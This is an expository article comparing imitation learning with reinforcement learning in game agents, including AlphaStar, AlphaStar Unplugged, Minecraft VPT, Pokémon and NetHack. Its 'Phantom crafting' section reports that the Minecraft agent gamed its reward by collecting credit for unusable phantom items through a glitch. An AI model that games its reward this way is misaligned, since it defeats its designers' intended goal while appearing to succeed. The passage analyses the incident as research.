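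These changes don't show that the agent gained new skills. AlphaStar Supervised could already build every unit in the game, so a new mix means building the same units in different proportions. The final Zerg agent also seems to have used a rather narrow army. Han and colleagues counted the units in AlphaStar's ladder replays and found that it made only Roaches, Zerglings, Ravagers and Queens against other Zerg players, though AlphaStar Final played just six such games.

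Evidence on robustness comes from 17 agents trained to follow particular human plans, such as a cannon rush or early flying units. The main agents didn't train against these, yet beat a growing share of them as the league went on. The graph's caption has this backwards, with a growing share of the 17 beating the main agents, but the graph's axis and the main text both show that the main agents improved. The main exploiters also became less successful over time. Still, the 17 came from the same training method and drew their plans from human games, so they test unfamiliar versions of human strategies more than truly foreign ones.

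It may be hard to say, even in principle, whether an opening was new to the clone. Suppose an opening consists of 20 building decisions, and the clone makes the required choice half the time at each one. It then plays the whole opening about once in a million games. If reinforcement learning raises the probability of each choice to 90%, the agent plays the opening in about one game in eight. No single decision has changed very much, and a KL penalty would allow the change if the opening won enough games. Yet the opening counts as a new skill if the test is whether the clone would produce it in a practical number of attempts. The replays of the ladder games are public, but 30 games per race from AlphaStar Supervised are far too few to catch an opening that rare.

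## Can reinforcement learning beat imitation on the same recorded StarCraft II games?

AlphaStar improved on the ladder because it learned from wins and losses instead of from human choices, and because it played a vast number of new games. Offline reinforcement learning separates these two changes because it learns from a fixed set of recorded games, as cloning does. If both methods train the same network on the same recordings, the main remaining difference is that only offline reinforcement learning takes into account who won.

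Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaStar Unplugged*, made this comparison at DeepMind with a large set of StarCraft II replays.

### The same 2.8 million episodes

The team used about 1.4 million ladder games between players above 3,500 MMR, the cutoff Vinyals and colleagues used for AlphaStar. Each game gives one episode per player, for 2.8 million episodes and more than 30 years of play in total. An average game has about 15,000 internal steps, but the training data keep only the steps when the player acted, which makes an episode 12 times shorter.

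The agents could train only on the recorded games. A single network had to play all three races on ten maps, whereas AlphaStar had a separate network for each race. The agents played new games only so that the team could measure their strength. Those games still had some indirect influence, because the team tuned its settings and dropped weak candidates based on their win rate against the "very hard" bot, the strongest built-in opponent that doesn't cheat.

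Finished agents played seven fixed opponents, which were the very hard bot, with its rating set at 1,000 Elo, and the team's own six reference agents. Two of the six were cloned agents, two were trained with a method called actor-critic, and two were versions of MuZero, a DeepMind algorithm that plans with a learned model of the game. The paper's Elo formula has a sign error that gives the stronger player the lower chance of winning, but the usual formula fits the reported results.

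### One step away from human play

The successful method starts with cloning, in which the network learns to predict human actions. At the same time, it learns a value function, on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The training target is the result of the recorded game, so this is also supervised learning. The value function correctly predicts the eventual winner in 72% of situations.

The team then copied the clone and trained the copy further on the same recordings. In simplified form, the rule for each recorded action a is

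change in weights ∝ ρ × (value after a − value before a) × gradient of log p(a|s)

This is AlphaGo's policy gradient with a different multiplier. Suppose the value is 0.10 before a player orders a new base and 0.25 afterwards. The update strengthens that order in proportion to 0.15. If another player attacks in a similar situation and the value falls from 0.10 to −0.05, the update weakens the attack by the same amount. The factor ρ is the new policy's probability for the action divided by the clone's, capped at 1, which gives less weight to actions the new policy now seldom takes. The full method looks 32 to 64 recorded actions ahead instead of one.

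The value function stays fixed during this stage. It estimates how the game would end if play continued as it did in the recordings, even as the policy changes. Researchers call this one-step improvement, because training improves the policy once on human play and does not estimate how good the improved policy is. According to *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the benefit is that training never has to evaluate actions outside the recorded data.

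Mathieu and colleagues applied the improvement only to the type of action and its timing, while the clone still chose the units and targets. They also trained an "emphatic" variant, which weights the updates to keep training stable.

The MuZero agent instead gets its improvement from search during play, which doesn't update its weights. It learns a policy, a value function and a model of how the game responds to actions, all from the recordings. When it plays, it samples about 20 actions from its policy and searches through their predicted consequences before choosing one.

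### Why a second step failed

Actor-critic methods normally update the value function along with the policy, so that it estimates how well the new policy would do. When the team tried this, the agent's win rate rose at first and then declined. Meanwhile, ρ fell much faster than with the fixed value function, a sign that the policy was moving far from the clone.

Learning from recorded games is difficult because the new policy didn't play any of them. Training has to infer the policy's value from human games that resemble its play, and fewer of them do as it moves away from human play. Errors in the value function then push the policy toward actions that only look good. An agent that played new games would try those actions, lose, and correct the estimates, but an offline agent can't. *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation* (2021) attributes such failures to a shrinking supply of relevant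 data and to repeated optimization against the same mistaken estimates, which amplifies the errors each round.

Training MuZero on the results of its own search also failed. The policy quickly collapsed to a few actions with inflated values. In a further test, a new model trained on actions chosen by one round of search played worse with a second round of search than without it.

Q-learning did worst. It estimates a value for each possible action and prefers the action with the highest estimate. By the team's count, StarCraft II allows about 10^26 actions at each step, compared with 18 in an Atari game, and almost none of them appear in the data for any given situation. Picking the highest estimate also favors overestimates. If 100 actions are all worth 0 and the estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest of the 100 will average about 0.25. Mathieu and colleagues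 estimated values only for the type of action, but their Q-learning agents still won no games against the very hard bot. Four methods that use action values but stay close to recorded play won 83–84%, no better than the 84% for the agent trained only by imitation.

The result of a game is also a weak signal about the quality of its moves. As Mathieu and colleagues point out, the loser of a game between two professionals would consistently beat the winner of a game between two weak players. They therefore give their network the player's skill rating (MMR) as an input during training and set it to the maximum when the agent plays. The clones also get this input, so they already have a way to imitate the better players in the data.

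### What the result of the game was worth

The table gives each agent's Elo rating and the win rate against the plain clone that the rating implies.

| Agent | Elo | Expected win rate against the plain clone |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning | 1,380 | |
| MuZero without search | 1,425 | 56% |
| Fine-tuned cloning | 1,485 | 65% |
| Offline actor-critic | 1,548 | 72% |
| Emphatic actor-critic | 1,563 | 74% |
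| MuZero with search | 1,578 | 76% |
| AlphaStar Final | 2,968 | over 99.9% |

Offline reinforcement learning therefore beat the plain clone, trained by imitation on the same games, by 168 to 198 points. The fine-tuned clone closed 105 points of that gap with a second round of cloning on top players' wins, which AlphaStar's clone had also received. It is also the fairer comparison for the two actor-critic agents, because it and both agents trained on a billion additional frames after the plain clone had finished. Offline actor-critic would win 59% of its games against the fine-tuned clone, and the emphatic variant would win 61%.

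Even in that comparison, both methods use rewards. Fine-tuning uses game results to select which games to copy, while actor-critic uses them to select which actions within a game to copy more.

Most of MuZero's gain comes from the search, which added 153 points to the same trained network. *World Models for Policy Refinement in StarCraft II* (2026) reports a similar result for agents built on language models. Qwen3-8B, a small language model, won 5 of 100 matches against the very hard bot, while an agent of the same size that used a learned model to predict the game a few seconds ahead won 23. Both agents are far weaker than the 2023 clones, although the setups differ too much for an exact comparison.

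AlphaStar Final is rated 1,390 Elo points above the best offline agent, which would win about one game in 3,000 against it. Its exact rating is unreliable because it won essentially all its games, and Elo has no upper limit for a player who never loses. Offline reinforcement learning closed about an eighth of the rating gap between the plain clone and AlphaStar Final. The rest can't be credited to new games alone, because AlphaStar Final also had race-specific networks and, according to Mathieu and colleagues, several orders of magnitude more computing power.

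### The 90% win rate

The paper's abstract reports a 90% win rate against the "previously published AlphaStar behavior cloning agent". That agent is a version of AlphaStar Supervised trained to play all three races, and is rated 1,171. Offline actor-critic and MuZero with search each won 90% of their games against it, and the emphatic variant won 93%.

The new plain clone was already 209 points stronger than the old clone, which implies a 77% win rate against it without reinforcement learning. So more than half of the 377 points between the old clone and offline actor-critic come from better cloning. Choices unrelated to rewards made a large difference. Increasing the number of observations in each training step from 8,192 to 32,768 raised the clone's win rate against the very hard bot from 70% to 84%. Removing the memory module that the original AlphaStar used raised it by the same amount.

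DeepMind also had a stronger clone in 2019. With a separate network for each race and fine-tuning on games by top players, AlphaStar Supervised has a rating of 1,545 on this scale, about the same as offline actor-critic at 1,548. The newer agent had a harder task because it played every race with one network. In the older agents, specializing by race added 109 points even without fine-tuning. Still, the 90% figure doesn't show that reinforcement learning is the way to get the strongest possible Protoss player from these recordings. Nobody has reported a race-specific agent trained with the newer cloning recipe, or one that adds actor-critic training to a fine-tuned clone.

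Better cloning has narrowed the gap in other domains too. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, reports that cloning alone can match many popular offline methods on standard simulated control tasks if the policy can represent several good actions in the same situation. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends cloning as the first baseline in any offline study.

### Fewer, better games and a lower temperature

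If a clone copies its data, copying only the best players might seem an easy improvement. Mathieu and colleagues found the opposite when they trained on top players' games from the start:

| Games used for cloning | Episodes | Win rate against the very hard bot |
|---|---|---|
| All players above 3,500 MMR | 2,776,466 | 84% |
| Players above 6,000 MMR | 64,894 | 65% |
| Players above 6,000 MMR, wins only | 32,447 | 51% |
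| All, then wins above 6,200 MMR | 2,776,466, then 21,836 | 89% |

The network needs many games to learn how StarCraft II works, and weaker players' games work well for this. A small set of excellent games can then shift its style. Extra games matter less beyond a certain point, and training on a tenth of the full dataset gave nearly the same result as training on all of it.

Lowering the sampling temperature, which makes an agent more likely to choose the actions its policy already favors, helped every agent. The team chose a temperature of 0.8, which raises each probability to the power 1.25 and rescales the results to sum to 1. If a policy gives a blunder a 2% probability and a single good action 98%, the blunder's probability falls to about 0.8%.

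| Agent | Win rate at temperature 1 | At 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning | 84% | 88% |
| Fine-tuned cloning | 90% | 95% |
| Offline actor-critic | 93% | 98% |
| Emphatic actor-critic | 93% | 97% |

This comparison is close to the test that was missing for AlphaGo, whose RL network may have beaten the clone partly because the clone's random draws produced blunders. In StarCraft II, the clone won 88% of games at a temperature of 0.8, while offline actor-critic won 93% at a temperature of 1, so reducing randomness everywhere doesn't reproduce the whole gain. Actor-critic training can make the policy more decisive where the recorded results favor one action and leave it unchanged elsewhere. But the fine-tuned clone at 0.8 did slightly better than actor-critic at 1, so imitation with fine-tuning and a lower temperature covers most of the difference against this bot. Win rates against the bot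 are a poor way to compare agents that beat it more than nine times in ten, and the Elo ratings, which also use stronger opponents, are better evidence. Those ratings appear to use the lower temperature already, since the win rates reported with them match the 0.8 column.

### When should reinforcement learning win?

Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, compare the two methods mathematically for tasks where the total reward has a fixed limit, as with a single win or loss. Let H be the length of the task, S the number of possible situations and N the number of recorded steps. C measures how far the recorded play is from the best possible play, with C = 1 if an optimal player made the recordings. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the guaranteed limits on the shortfall from optimal play are

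cloning: (C − 1) × H/2 + S × H/N

offline reinforcement learning: √(C × S × H/N) + C × S × H/N

Every term that contains N shrinks as the number of recordings grows. The first term for cloning does not contain N, so a clone of mediocre players remains mediocre however many games it is trained on. If the recordings come from an optimal player, that term is zero, and Kumar and colleagues prove that no offline method can then do better than cloning in the worst case.

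Even when the recorded play is nearly optimal, reinforcement learning can beat imitation if only a few moments are critical. For example, a robot reaching for an object can approach it in many ways but must grip it precisely. Imitation trains the robot to copy the demonstrator's exact choices throughout, while reinforcement learning can settle quickly on any good action in the easy parts. StarCraft II probably has some of this structure. It also has long games, imperfect players and a single reward at the end, which all favor reinforcement learning in this analysis.

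Experimental results are mixed. In a simulated grasping task, offline reinforcement learning trained on noisy demonstrations succeeded 86% of the time, while cloning trained on an equal amount of expert data succeeded 15% of the time. On four sets of human demonstrations with a simulated robot hand, carefully tuned reinforcement learning did about as well as cloning. Without that tuning, it generally did worse.

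*Learning Partial Action Replacement in Offline MARL* (2026) shows the same dependence on data in small StarCraft II battles, which are much simpler than the full game. On one map with expert recordings, cloning won 97% of battles and the paper's new offline method won 100%. On mixed recordings, cloning won 44% and the new method 97%. Two well-known offline methods, IQL and AWAC, won only 19% and 14% on the mixed recordings, so whether reinforcement learning beats cloning on weaker data depends on the algorithm.

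Kumar and colleagues argue that several steps of policy improvement should beat one on long tasks, because the agent can combine good parts of different games, and their Atari results support this. In AlphaStar Unplugged, which used the full StarCraft II game, only a single step worked. The likely reason is that the recordings don't include all the situations and actions that matter for optimal play. Kumar and colleagues' proof assumes that they do, which is far more plausible with Atari's 18 actions than with StarCraft II's 10^26. *A Tutorial* (2025), on offline reinforcement learning theory, describes cases in which such assumptions fail and no algorithm can succeed without an impractically large amount of data. *Hokoff* (2024), which introduces a rival benchmark, criticizes the StarCraft II data for containing only human replays and therefore too little variety.

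In Kumar and colleagues' bound, cloning's shortfall grows with the length of the task even when the demonstrator is excellent. Foster and colleagues' analysis weakens this part of the argument for offline reinforcement learning in games with a single payoff at the end. In their tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the clone's normalized shortfall did not grow with the length of the task. But they measure the shortfall from the demonstrator, not from the best possible player, so their result does not affect the first cloning term. This suggests that for StarCraft II, the recorded players being far from optimal is a better reason to expect a gain from offline reinforcement learning than the length of the games.

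### A second large test, in Pokémon

*Human-Level Competitive Pokémon via Scalable Offline Reinforcement Learning with Transformers* (Grigsby, Xie et al., 2025) makes a similar comparison using about 475,000 human battles from Pokémon Showdown, a website for competitive play. Its method gives each recorded move a weight in the cloning objective. Plain cloning gives every move a weight of 1. The simplest reinforcement learning variant gives a weight of 1 to moves that a learned value function rates above the policy's average and 0 to the rest, so the agent imitates only the higher-rated moves.

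In Pokémon, reinforcement learning agents clearly outperformed clones of the same design when both played the same cloned opponent, and the choice among several variants hardly mattered. AlphaStar Unplugged tested a method from the same family on StarCraft II and found no gain. Pokémon offers nine choices per turn, so recorded battles give much more evidence about the value of each choice than recorded StarCraft II games do, which may explain the difference.

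The largest agent trained only on human battles had an estimated 41–58% chance of beating a randomly chosen player on the website, depending on the version of the game. Grigsby and colleagues then had their agents play each other with deliberately unusual teams and retrained on those battles together with the human ones. The estimate rose to 64–80%, which put the best agent in the top 10% of active players. This gain did not come from the learning rule alone, because the agents had also seen new games. The type of game mattered too. One agent that trained further on battles against recent versions of itself with realistic teams became much better at beating itself but improved only inconsistently against people.

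## What did reinforcement learning add to the Minecraft agent VPT?

Go servers and StarCraft II replays record every move a player makes. Most records of Minecraft play are videos, which show the screen but not the player's key presses and mouse movements, so OpenAI had to infer these actions before it could train an agent to imitate them.

### Guessing the keys behind 70,000 hours of video

The VPT team paid contractors to play Minecraft with software that recorded their keys and mouse. It used 1,962 hours of these recordings to train an inverse dynamics model, a network that takes 128 consecutive frames and infers what the player pressed at each one. This is much easier than predicting what a player will do next, because the input includes frames from after each action as well as before. If the inventory screen is closed in one frame and open in the next, the player almost certainly pressed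 the inventory key. The model identified 90.6% of key presses correctly on recordings it wasn't trained on, and it needed about a hundredth of the data that a cloned policy did.

The team then collected about 270,000 hours of Minecraft videos from the web and filtered out segments with logos, webcam pictures or other game modes. The model labeled the remaining 70,000 hours with its estimates of the players' actions, and a policy with half a billion weights learned to predict those labels. This cloning stage took nine days on 720 graphics processors. Baker and colleagues call the resulting policy the foundation model. It takes a small image of the screen as input and chooses an action 20 times a second.

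VPT doesn't match the pace of human play exactly. People do nothing in about 35% of frames, but early models trained to imitate them often did nothing in more than 95%, so the developers removed the idle frames from the training data.

In one-hour games that began in a fresh world, the foundation model chopped trees, turned the logs into planks and sometimes made a crafting table, the workbench needed for most later items. It also swam, hunted animals and took items from village chests. It got no further in crafting than the table, and it made only 0.19 tables an hour, while the contractors made 5.44 and took about 50 seconds to make their first.

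### More cloning, with two different results

Baker and colleagues next trained the model to imitate early-game play. They used about 3,000 hours of the same web videos, taking only the first five minutes of those whose titles or descriptions suggested a new world. The model then made 2.5 times as many crafting tables and 6.1 times as many planks as before, and collected 4.3 times as many logs. The team saw no new behaviors, "only a refinement of existing skills".

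The other set was 420 hours of play in which contractors built a simple house in ten minutes. Many of them started by making a wooden pickaxe and then stone tools, and the model learned to make them too. A proficient player takes a median of 1.2 minutes to make the wooden pickaxe and 2.3 minutes to make stone tools. Imitation alone therefore added behaviors that the foundation model had never shown, so a new behavior after further training isn't by itself evidence of what reinforcement learning can do.

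Baker and colleagues also report that the model made 213 times as many crafting tables after this training. From a starting rate of 0.19 an hour, that would be about 40 an hour, over seven times the contractors' rate in ordinary play. Either the model made far more tables than it needed or the comparison uses a different baseline, so the multiple is best read as just a very large increase.

The foundation model had probably learned more than its play showed. Its crafting stopped improving a third of the way through training, but later versions kept giving better results after further training on the house-building games. A much smaller model with 71 million weights, trained to imitate the same videos, did occasionally make wooden tools without further training. But after training on the house-building games, it was the weakest of the three sizes tested, and the largest was the best. Baker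 and colleagues suspect that the larger models had become too used to the look of web videos, which differs slightly from that of the game they were tested in. If so, the larger models already had the skill but needed a little extra training to adjust to how the game looked.

### A reward for each step toward a diamond pickaxe

The reinforcement learning stage trained the agent to craft a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes of starting in a new world. The player has to make a crafting table and a wooden pickaxe, dig cobblestone, make a stone pickaxe and a furnace, mine iron ore, smelt it into ingots, make an iron pickaxe and then find three diamonds. Proficient players usually need more than 20 minutes.

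The agent received a reward for each of 15 kinds of item, with larger rewards for items later in the sequence. Wooden and stone items were worth 1 point each, coal and torches 2, and iron items 4. Three diamonds were worth 8 points in total, and a diamond pickaxe was worth another 8. For bulk materials such as planks, these points were for a full batch. The total was 24 points for everything through the iron pickaxe and 40 for the whole sequence. The team capped the rewards for all items except diamonds and diamond pickaxes.

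Reinforcement learning ran for about six days on 80 GPUs, with nearly 57,000 CPUs running the game. The agent played about 1.3 million episodes, or roughly 230,000 hours of Minecraft, more than three times the length of the video the foundation model learned from.

To save computing power, the team used a model half as large for reinforcement learning, with 248 million weights. The rate of 0.19 crafting tables an hour therefore comes from a different network than the one that reinforcement learning improved, and from games six times as long. VPT has no exact before-and-after comparison like the match between AlphaGo's two networks.

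As in AlphaStar, a KL penalty kept the agent close to the behavioral clone it started from, but the penalty weakened during training. Its weight started at 0.2 and was multiplied by 0.9995 after each of roughly 4,000 rounds, ending at about 0.027. Baker and colleagues found that a high weight kept the agent from pursuing the reward and a low one failed to protect the clone's skills, so they started high and let the weight decay.

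The penalty also replaced the bonus for random behavior that many reinforcement learning methods use to encourage exploration. With the penalty, an agent that can't yet tell which action is better does what a human player would probably do.

### Better than the contractors at iron, worse at the last step

The agent was trained to imitate the web videos, then the early-game set, and was then trained with reinforcement learning. It made an iron pickaxe in over 80% of episodes, collected diamonds in almost 20% and crafted a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%. Human contractors asked to make a diamond pickaxe obtained those items in 57%, 15% and 12% of attempts. Earlier agents, which used simplified controls, had found diamonds in about 0.1% of 15-minute episodes.

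Baker and colleagues call the agent human-level at obtaining iron pickaxes and diamonds. The team describes the humans in the comparison as proficient, but they were freelancers recruited through an advertisement that said no Minecraft experience was necessary. They had 20 minutes for the task, and the human percentages appear to count only what they had obtained after ten, so they may have been pacing themselves for a longer game.

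After finding diamonds, the contractors made the pickaxe about four times in five, compared with about one time in eight for the agent. The agent may often have found fewer than the three diamonds it needed, or run out of time. Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues (2024) report in *Interpretability in Action* that the finished agent's successful attempts took three to ten minutes, so some ended close to the time limit.

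The early-game clone could obtain only the first four of the 15 items: logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables. It never obtained an iron pickaxe, but after reinforcement learning the agent did so in 80% of episodes. None of the comparisons in Go or StarCraft II started from a success rate of zero.

### Four training runs

To find out which ingredients mattered, the team trained agents from different starting points.

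| Starting point | KL penalty | What the agent learned to obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | No | Sticks now and then, never logs reliably |
| Foundation model | Yes | Everything up to iron ore and furnaces |
| Early-game model | No | Logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables |
| Early-game model | Yes | Everything, with a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of episodes |

With the same reward and a similar amount of play, but no cloning, the agent that started from random weights achieved almost nothing. It got its few sticks by breaking leaves, a slow method that needs no logs.

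The agent reached an average reward of about 13 when reinforcement learning started from the foundation model, but it never learned to smelt iron. It reached 25 when reinforcement learning started from the early-game model. The early-game model had spent more of its training on the opening minutes of play, but those videos were part of the 70,000 hours used to train the foundation model, so the better run had no extra information about Minecraft.

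The best clone was a worse starting point for reinforcement learning than a weaker one. In a preliminary test with somewhat different settings, the team started reinforcement learning from the house-building model, which could already make stone tools. It was ahead at first, but the early-game model overtook it after 800,000 episodes and was more likely to smelt iron. Similarly, AlphaGo's clone guided the search better than the stronger RL network did. In both cases, how well a policy played alone was a poor measure of how useful it would be in the next stage.

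The run without the KL penalty stalled after about 100,000 episodes. The penalty wasn't the only difference between the runs, because Baker and colleagues also had to lower the learning rate to about a seventh of the usual value. At the usual rate, the agent without a penalty didn't even learn to collect logs. They tried five learning rates for this agent and kept the best, which made the comparison fair to it.

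Each experiment was run only once. The differences in the table are probably too large to be luck, but the agent might have learned smelting by chance in a repeat of the foundation-model run, or failed to learn it in a repeat of the best run.

The VPT team had recordings of contractors trying to make a diamond pickaxe, but used them only to measure how long people take. A model trained to imitate house-building games had learned to make stone tools, so one trained on the diamond pickaxe attempts might have learned to make iron tools. Without that comparison, it is unclear how much of the gain required reinforcement learning and how much could have come from imitating people doing the right task.

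### Did the clone already know how to smelt?

The run without the penalty gives some support to Baker and colleagues' suggestion that the clone had a latent ability to smelt iron, which it never showed in play. That run ended with exactly the four items that the early-game clone could already get, while the run with the penalty learned to get the other 11. The only information about Minecraft in the penalty comes from the frozen clone's probabilities, so the clone must have contained something that made those 11 items easier to learn.

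The cloned model could have helped the agent learn to smelt in either of two ways, even if the clone could not smelt itself. Staying close to human habits keeps exploration sensible, and Baker and colleagues suspect that the penalty for departing from the clone's behavior prevents damaging updates early in training, when the value function has not yet learned anything.

The foundation-model run is evidence on the other side. That agent had the penalty, mined ore and made furnaces, but never learned to smelt in more than a million episodes. Baker and colleagues think its chance of smelting was probably too low even when it had the materials. They don't report how often either clone smelts when it starts beside a furnace with ore and fuel, which would test this directly.

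Ordinary play can't replace that test. The foundation model never obtained a pickaxe in the 2,500 one-hour games used to measure it, so it never had a chance to smelt. Even if it had, seeing no successes in 2,500 games would only show that the rate is probably below one in 800. A behavior that appeared once in 10,000 episodes would occur about 130 times during the reinforcement learning stage, and the agent would receive a reward each time.

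The reward for every item also lets reinforcement learning build a long sequence out of steps that the clone performs only occasionally. Suppose that the clone, given the materials, manages each of five steps one time in ten. It then completes all five about once in 100,000 games. The first step alone occurs in a tenth of episodes, so reinforcement learning can reward it often enough to make it reliable. The second step then starts to appear in a tenth of episodes and becomes reliable in the same way, and so on. The agent eventually completes a sequence that the clone would practically never have completed, although training only made each step more frequent.

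This probably explains most of VPT's gain. Measured over whole games, reinforcement learning added a new skill, because the early-game clone would not have made an iron pickaxe in any practical number of games. A test of the individual steps might well show that the clone could already do all of them.

The more advanced habits that Baker and colleagues noticed also fit this reading. The agent learned to dig in efficient patterns, explore caves, return to a crafting table it had placed earlier and burn old wooden pickaxes as fuel. Experienced players do these things, and the videos probably include them.

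### Phantom crafting

The agent learned to exploit a glitch in the Minecraft setup, probably with little help from the videos. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of stories about AI systems that found unexpected solutions, describes the glitch. If a player clicks an item in the recipe book and closes the inventory before the ingredients reach the crafting grid, the item appears in the inventory without using up any ingredients. The player can't use the item, but the reward function counts it as obtained.

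The agent that started from the foundation model learned to collect rewards for phantom crafting tables. A phantom table earns the same point as a real one but can't be used to make a wooden pickaxe, so the agent couldn't reach any of the later steps. According to Dharna and colleagues, the researchers thought this was the main reason the run failed to learn even the prerequisites for a pickaxe.

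That story doesn't match the original paper, in which the same kind of run got as far as iron ore. Iron ore is mined, not crafted, so the glitch can't produce it, and collecting it requires a working stone pickaxe. The story may concern an earlier run, or the glitch may have occurred later in the sequence. An agent that made phantom furnaces would get the furnace reward but be unable to smelt, which is exactly where the published run stopped. This second explanation is a guess that neither source proposes. If it's right, the failure to smelt is much weaker evidence of what the clone had latently learned.

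Jeff Clune worked on both papers, so he is a good source for the story, but some of its details are imprecise. The story also mentions reinforcement learning on building houses and running farms, while the 2022 VPT paper reports it only for the diamond pickaxe.

The early-game agent avoided the trap. Dharna and colleagues relay the explanation that the videos it learned from had given it a stronger habit of crafting properly. Once an agent regularly gets as far as mining ore, a phantom table loses it far more in later rewards than the one point it gains. Cloning therefore helped here by making proper crafting common enough for its advantage to show up in training, which has nothing to do with skill at smelting.

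### What the diamond hunter stopped doing

Training rewarded the agent for one sequence of items, which narrowed its behavior. Jucys and colleagues describe a fixed routine in which it walks to the nearest tree, chops four logs and proceeds through the crafting steps. The first time they started it with enough logs for a crafting table, it threw the logs away and went looking for trees. They needed more than 500 further episodes to see this again, so a few games can give a very misleading idea of how common a behavior is.

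Researchers placed a villager in brown clothes under some leaves and fenced it in so that it couldn't move. In about 30% of episodes the agent punched it to death, apparently mistaking it for a tree trunk. The mistake could come from either imitation learning or reinforcement learning, because the model trained only to imitate people had also learned to recognize trees from images.

*GROOT* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared the three stages of VPT on a wider range of activities. Its benchmark has 30 Minecraft tasks, such as collecting wood, shearing a dyed sheep and building a snow golem. The researchers recorded ten short clips of each agent on each task, and human judges chose the better performance from pairs of clips. After 1,500 comparisons, the researchers rated the agents with Microsoft's TrueSkill system, which resembles Elo but also estimates how uncertain each rating is.

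| Agent | TrueSkill rating |
|---|---|
| Human players | 34.2 ± 1.0 |
| VPT, early-game clone | 22.2 ± 0.8 |
| VPT, foundation model | 20.7 ± 0.8 |
| VPT after reinforcement learning | 19.2 ± 0.9 |

The agent that could mine diamonds came last. It probably did worse than the early-game clone, since the gap between them is about two and a half times the combined uncertainty, but its gap to the foundation model could be due to chance. Cai and colleagues conclude that the agent has lost most abilities unrelated to getting diamonds, and remark that it first looks for trees wherever they put it.

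The benchmark can't quite show whether the diamond agent lost abilities or only stopped using them. None of the VPT agents accepts instructions, so an agent standing next to a sheep can't be told to shear it. The test measures what each agent happens to do in a given place, and the foundation model wanders and tries many things while the diamond agent follows one plan.

The agent may well have forgotten some skills despite the KL penalty, which had lost most of its weight by the end of training. If the team measured the divergence only in situations the agent visited, the penalty would also have done little to preserve skills that a diamond hunter never uses. To find out whether the agent had forgotten skills, researchers could reward both it and the early-game clone for one of the neglected tasks and compare how quickly they learn it.

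## Does reinforcement learning improve cloned NetHack agents?

VPT's clone never got far enough in ordinary Minecraft play to try smelting iron, so nobody could tell from that play whether it knew how. NetHack researchers have run the kind of test that was missing in Minecraft, by placing agents deep in the game and measuring how well they play from there. They also found that reinforcement learning without a safeguard can leave a clone far weaker than it was.

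NetHack, released in 1987, is a dungeon game drawn in text characters. The player must find the Amulet of Yendor in a dungeon of more than 50 levels and carry it back to the surface, but usually dies long before that. Every game has a new dungeon, so an agent can't memorize a route. According to *diff History for Neural Language Agents* (2023), players on a public server won about 0.96% of their games in January 2024. Researchers have usually rewarded agents for each increase in the game's score, which early on rises mainly when the character kills monsters and reaches new levels.

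### A bot as the demonstrator

The public server has recordings of 1.5 million human games, but like Minecraft videos, they show the screen and not the keys players pressed. For *Dungeons and Data*, Hambro, Raileanu and colleagues (2022) therefore also recorded AutoAscend, a program that had won a 2021 NetHack competition. AutoAscend works through a priority list of hand-written routines and uses no neural network. It keeps track of information about the monsters and objects it has met, and can solve some of the game's puzzles.

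In the competition, AutoAscend's mean score was nearly five times that of the best neural agent. By mean score, it would rank in the top 15% of the server's human players, or in the top third of those who had ever scored more than 2,000 points, a beginner's score. It is still far from winning, since winning games score orders of magnitude more.

Researchers can have a bot play as many games as they want and record every key it presses. The clone in *Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning in Single-Agent Games* (2023) learned from 115 billion steps played by the bot AutoAscend, about 33 times as many as Hambro and colleagues had released. It scores 5,218 points on average as a Human Monk, one of the easier characters. An earlier clone of the bot, with a network about a fifth as large, scored 1,059. Three offline reinforcement learning methods scored between 0 and 366, lower than both clones.

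### From 5,218 points to 647

Wołczyk and colleagues continued training the stronger clone with PPO, a policy gradient method that limits how much each update can change the policy. They trained agents with and without several safeguards against forgetting, and tested the final agents over 1,000 games.

| Training | Mean score | Average dungeon level |
|---|---|---|
| Clone, before reinforcement learning | 5,218 | not given |
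| Reinforcement learning from random weights | 776 | 1.06 |
| Reinforcement learning from the clone | 647 | 1.02 |
| The same, with protected weights | 3,976 | 1.41 |
| The same, with replayed cloning | 7,610 | 1.70 |
| The same, with kickstarting | 10,588 | 2.66 |

Plain fine-tuning cut the clone's score by about seven-eighths, to slightly below that of an agent trained without AutoAscend's games. In StarCraft II, plain fine-tuning had produced a small gain.

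The third method in the table, elastic weight consolidation, charges the agent for changing the weights that mattered most to the clone. The two best methods use a KL penalty, as AlphaStar and VPT did, and differ in where they measure it. With q for the frozen clone and p for the policy in training, the two penalties are

kickstarting: 0.5 × d × average of KL(q‖p) over situations that p visits

replayed cloning: 2 × average of KL(q‖p) over situations from stored games

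Here KL(q‖p) is the divergence between the two policies. The factor d starts at 1 and shrinks by 0.002% at every training step, so the weight on the kickstarting penalty halves about every 35,000 steps. The weight on replayed cloning stays constant. The situations stored for replay come from about 8,000 of AutoAscend's Human Monk games.

Kickstarting suits NetHack because the clone was trained on whole games. Its training data includes situations similar to any the new policy reaches, so its probabilities are a reasonable guide throughout the game. The penalty for departing from the clone applies as soon as the agent first reaches a deeper level.

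Kickstarting fails when the original policy has learned only part of the task. Wołczyk and colleagues trained an agent on the later rooms of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge and then had it play from the first room. Kickstarting would have made the agent copy the original policy even in the early rooms, which that policy had not learned to play. Replayed cloning worked because its stored situations came only from the later rooms.

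The KL penalty may not explain the whole gap with plain fine-tuning. The runs with the penalty also dropped the usual bonus for random behavior, and keeping it may have hurt the plain run. Wołczyk and colleagues list only one learning rate for NetHack, whereas Baker and colleagues had to cut theirs to about a seventh before a run without a penalty learned anything. With a lower learning rate, the plain run might not have collapsed so completely. An untrained value function, which Baker and colleagues suspected of causing early damage in Minecraft, is a less likely explanation here, because Wołczyk and colleagues trained the value function for 500 million steps, with the rest of the network frozen, before they let the policy change.

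### How learning one level erases the others

The clone can learn some skills for deeper levels from AutoAscend's games, which spread over many more levels than the clone's. Because the clone rarely leaves the first level, it may forget those skills during fine-tuning.

Wołczyk and colleagues reproduce the resulting damage in a task small enough to work out by hand. An agent has to walk right to fetch an apple and then left to bring it home. It observes only a number, −c on the way out and +c on the way back, and its policy has two weights, w and b:

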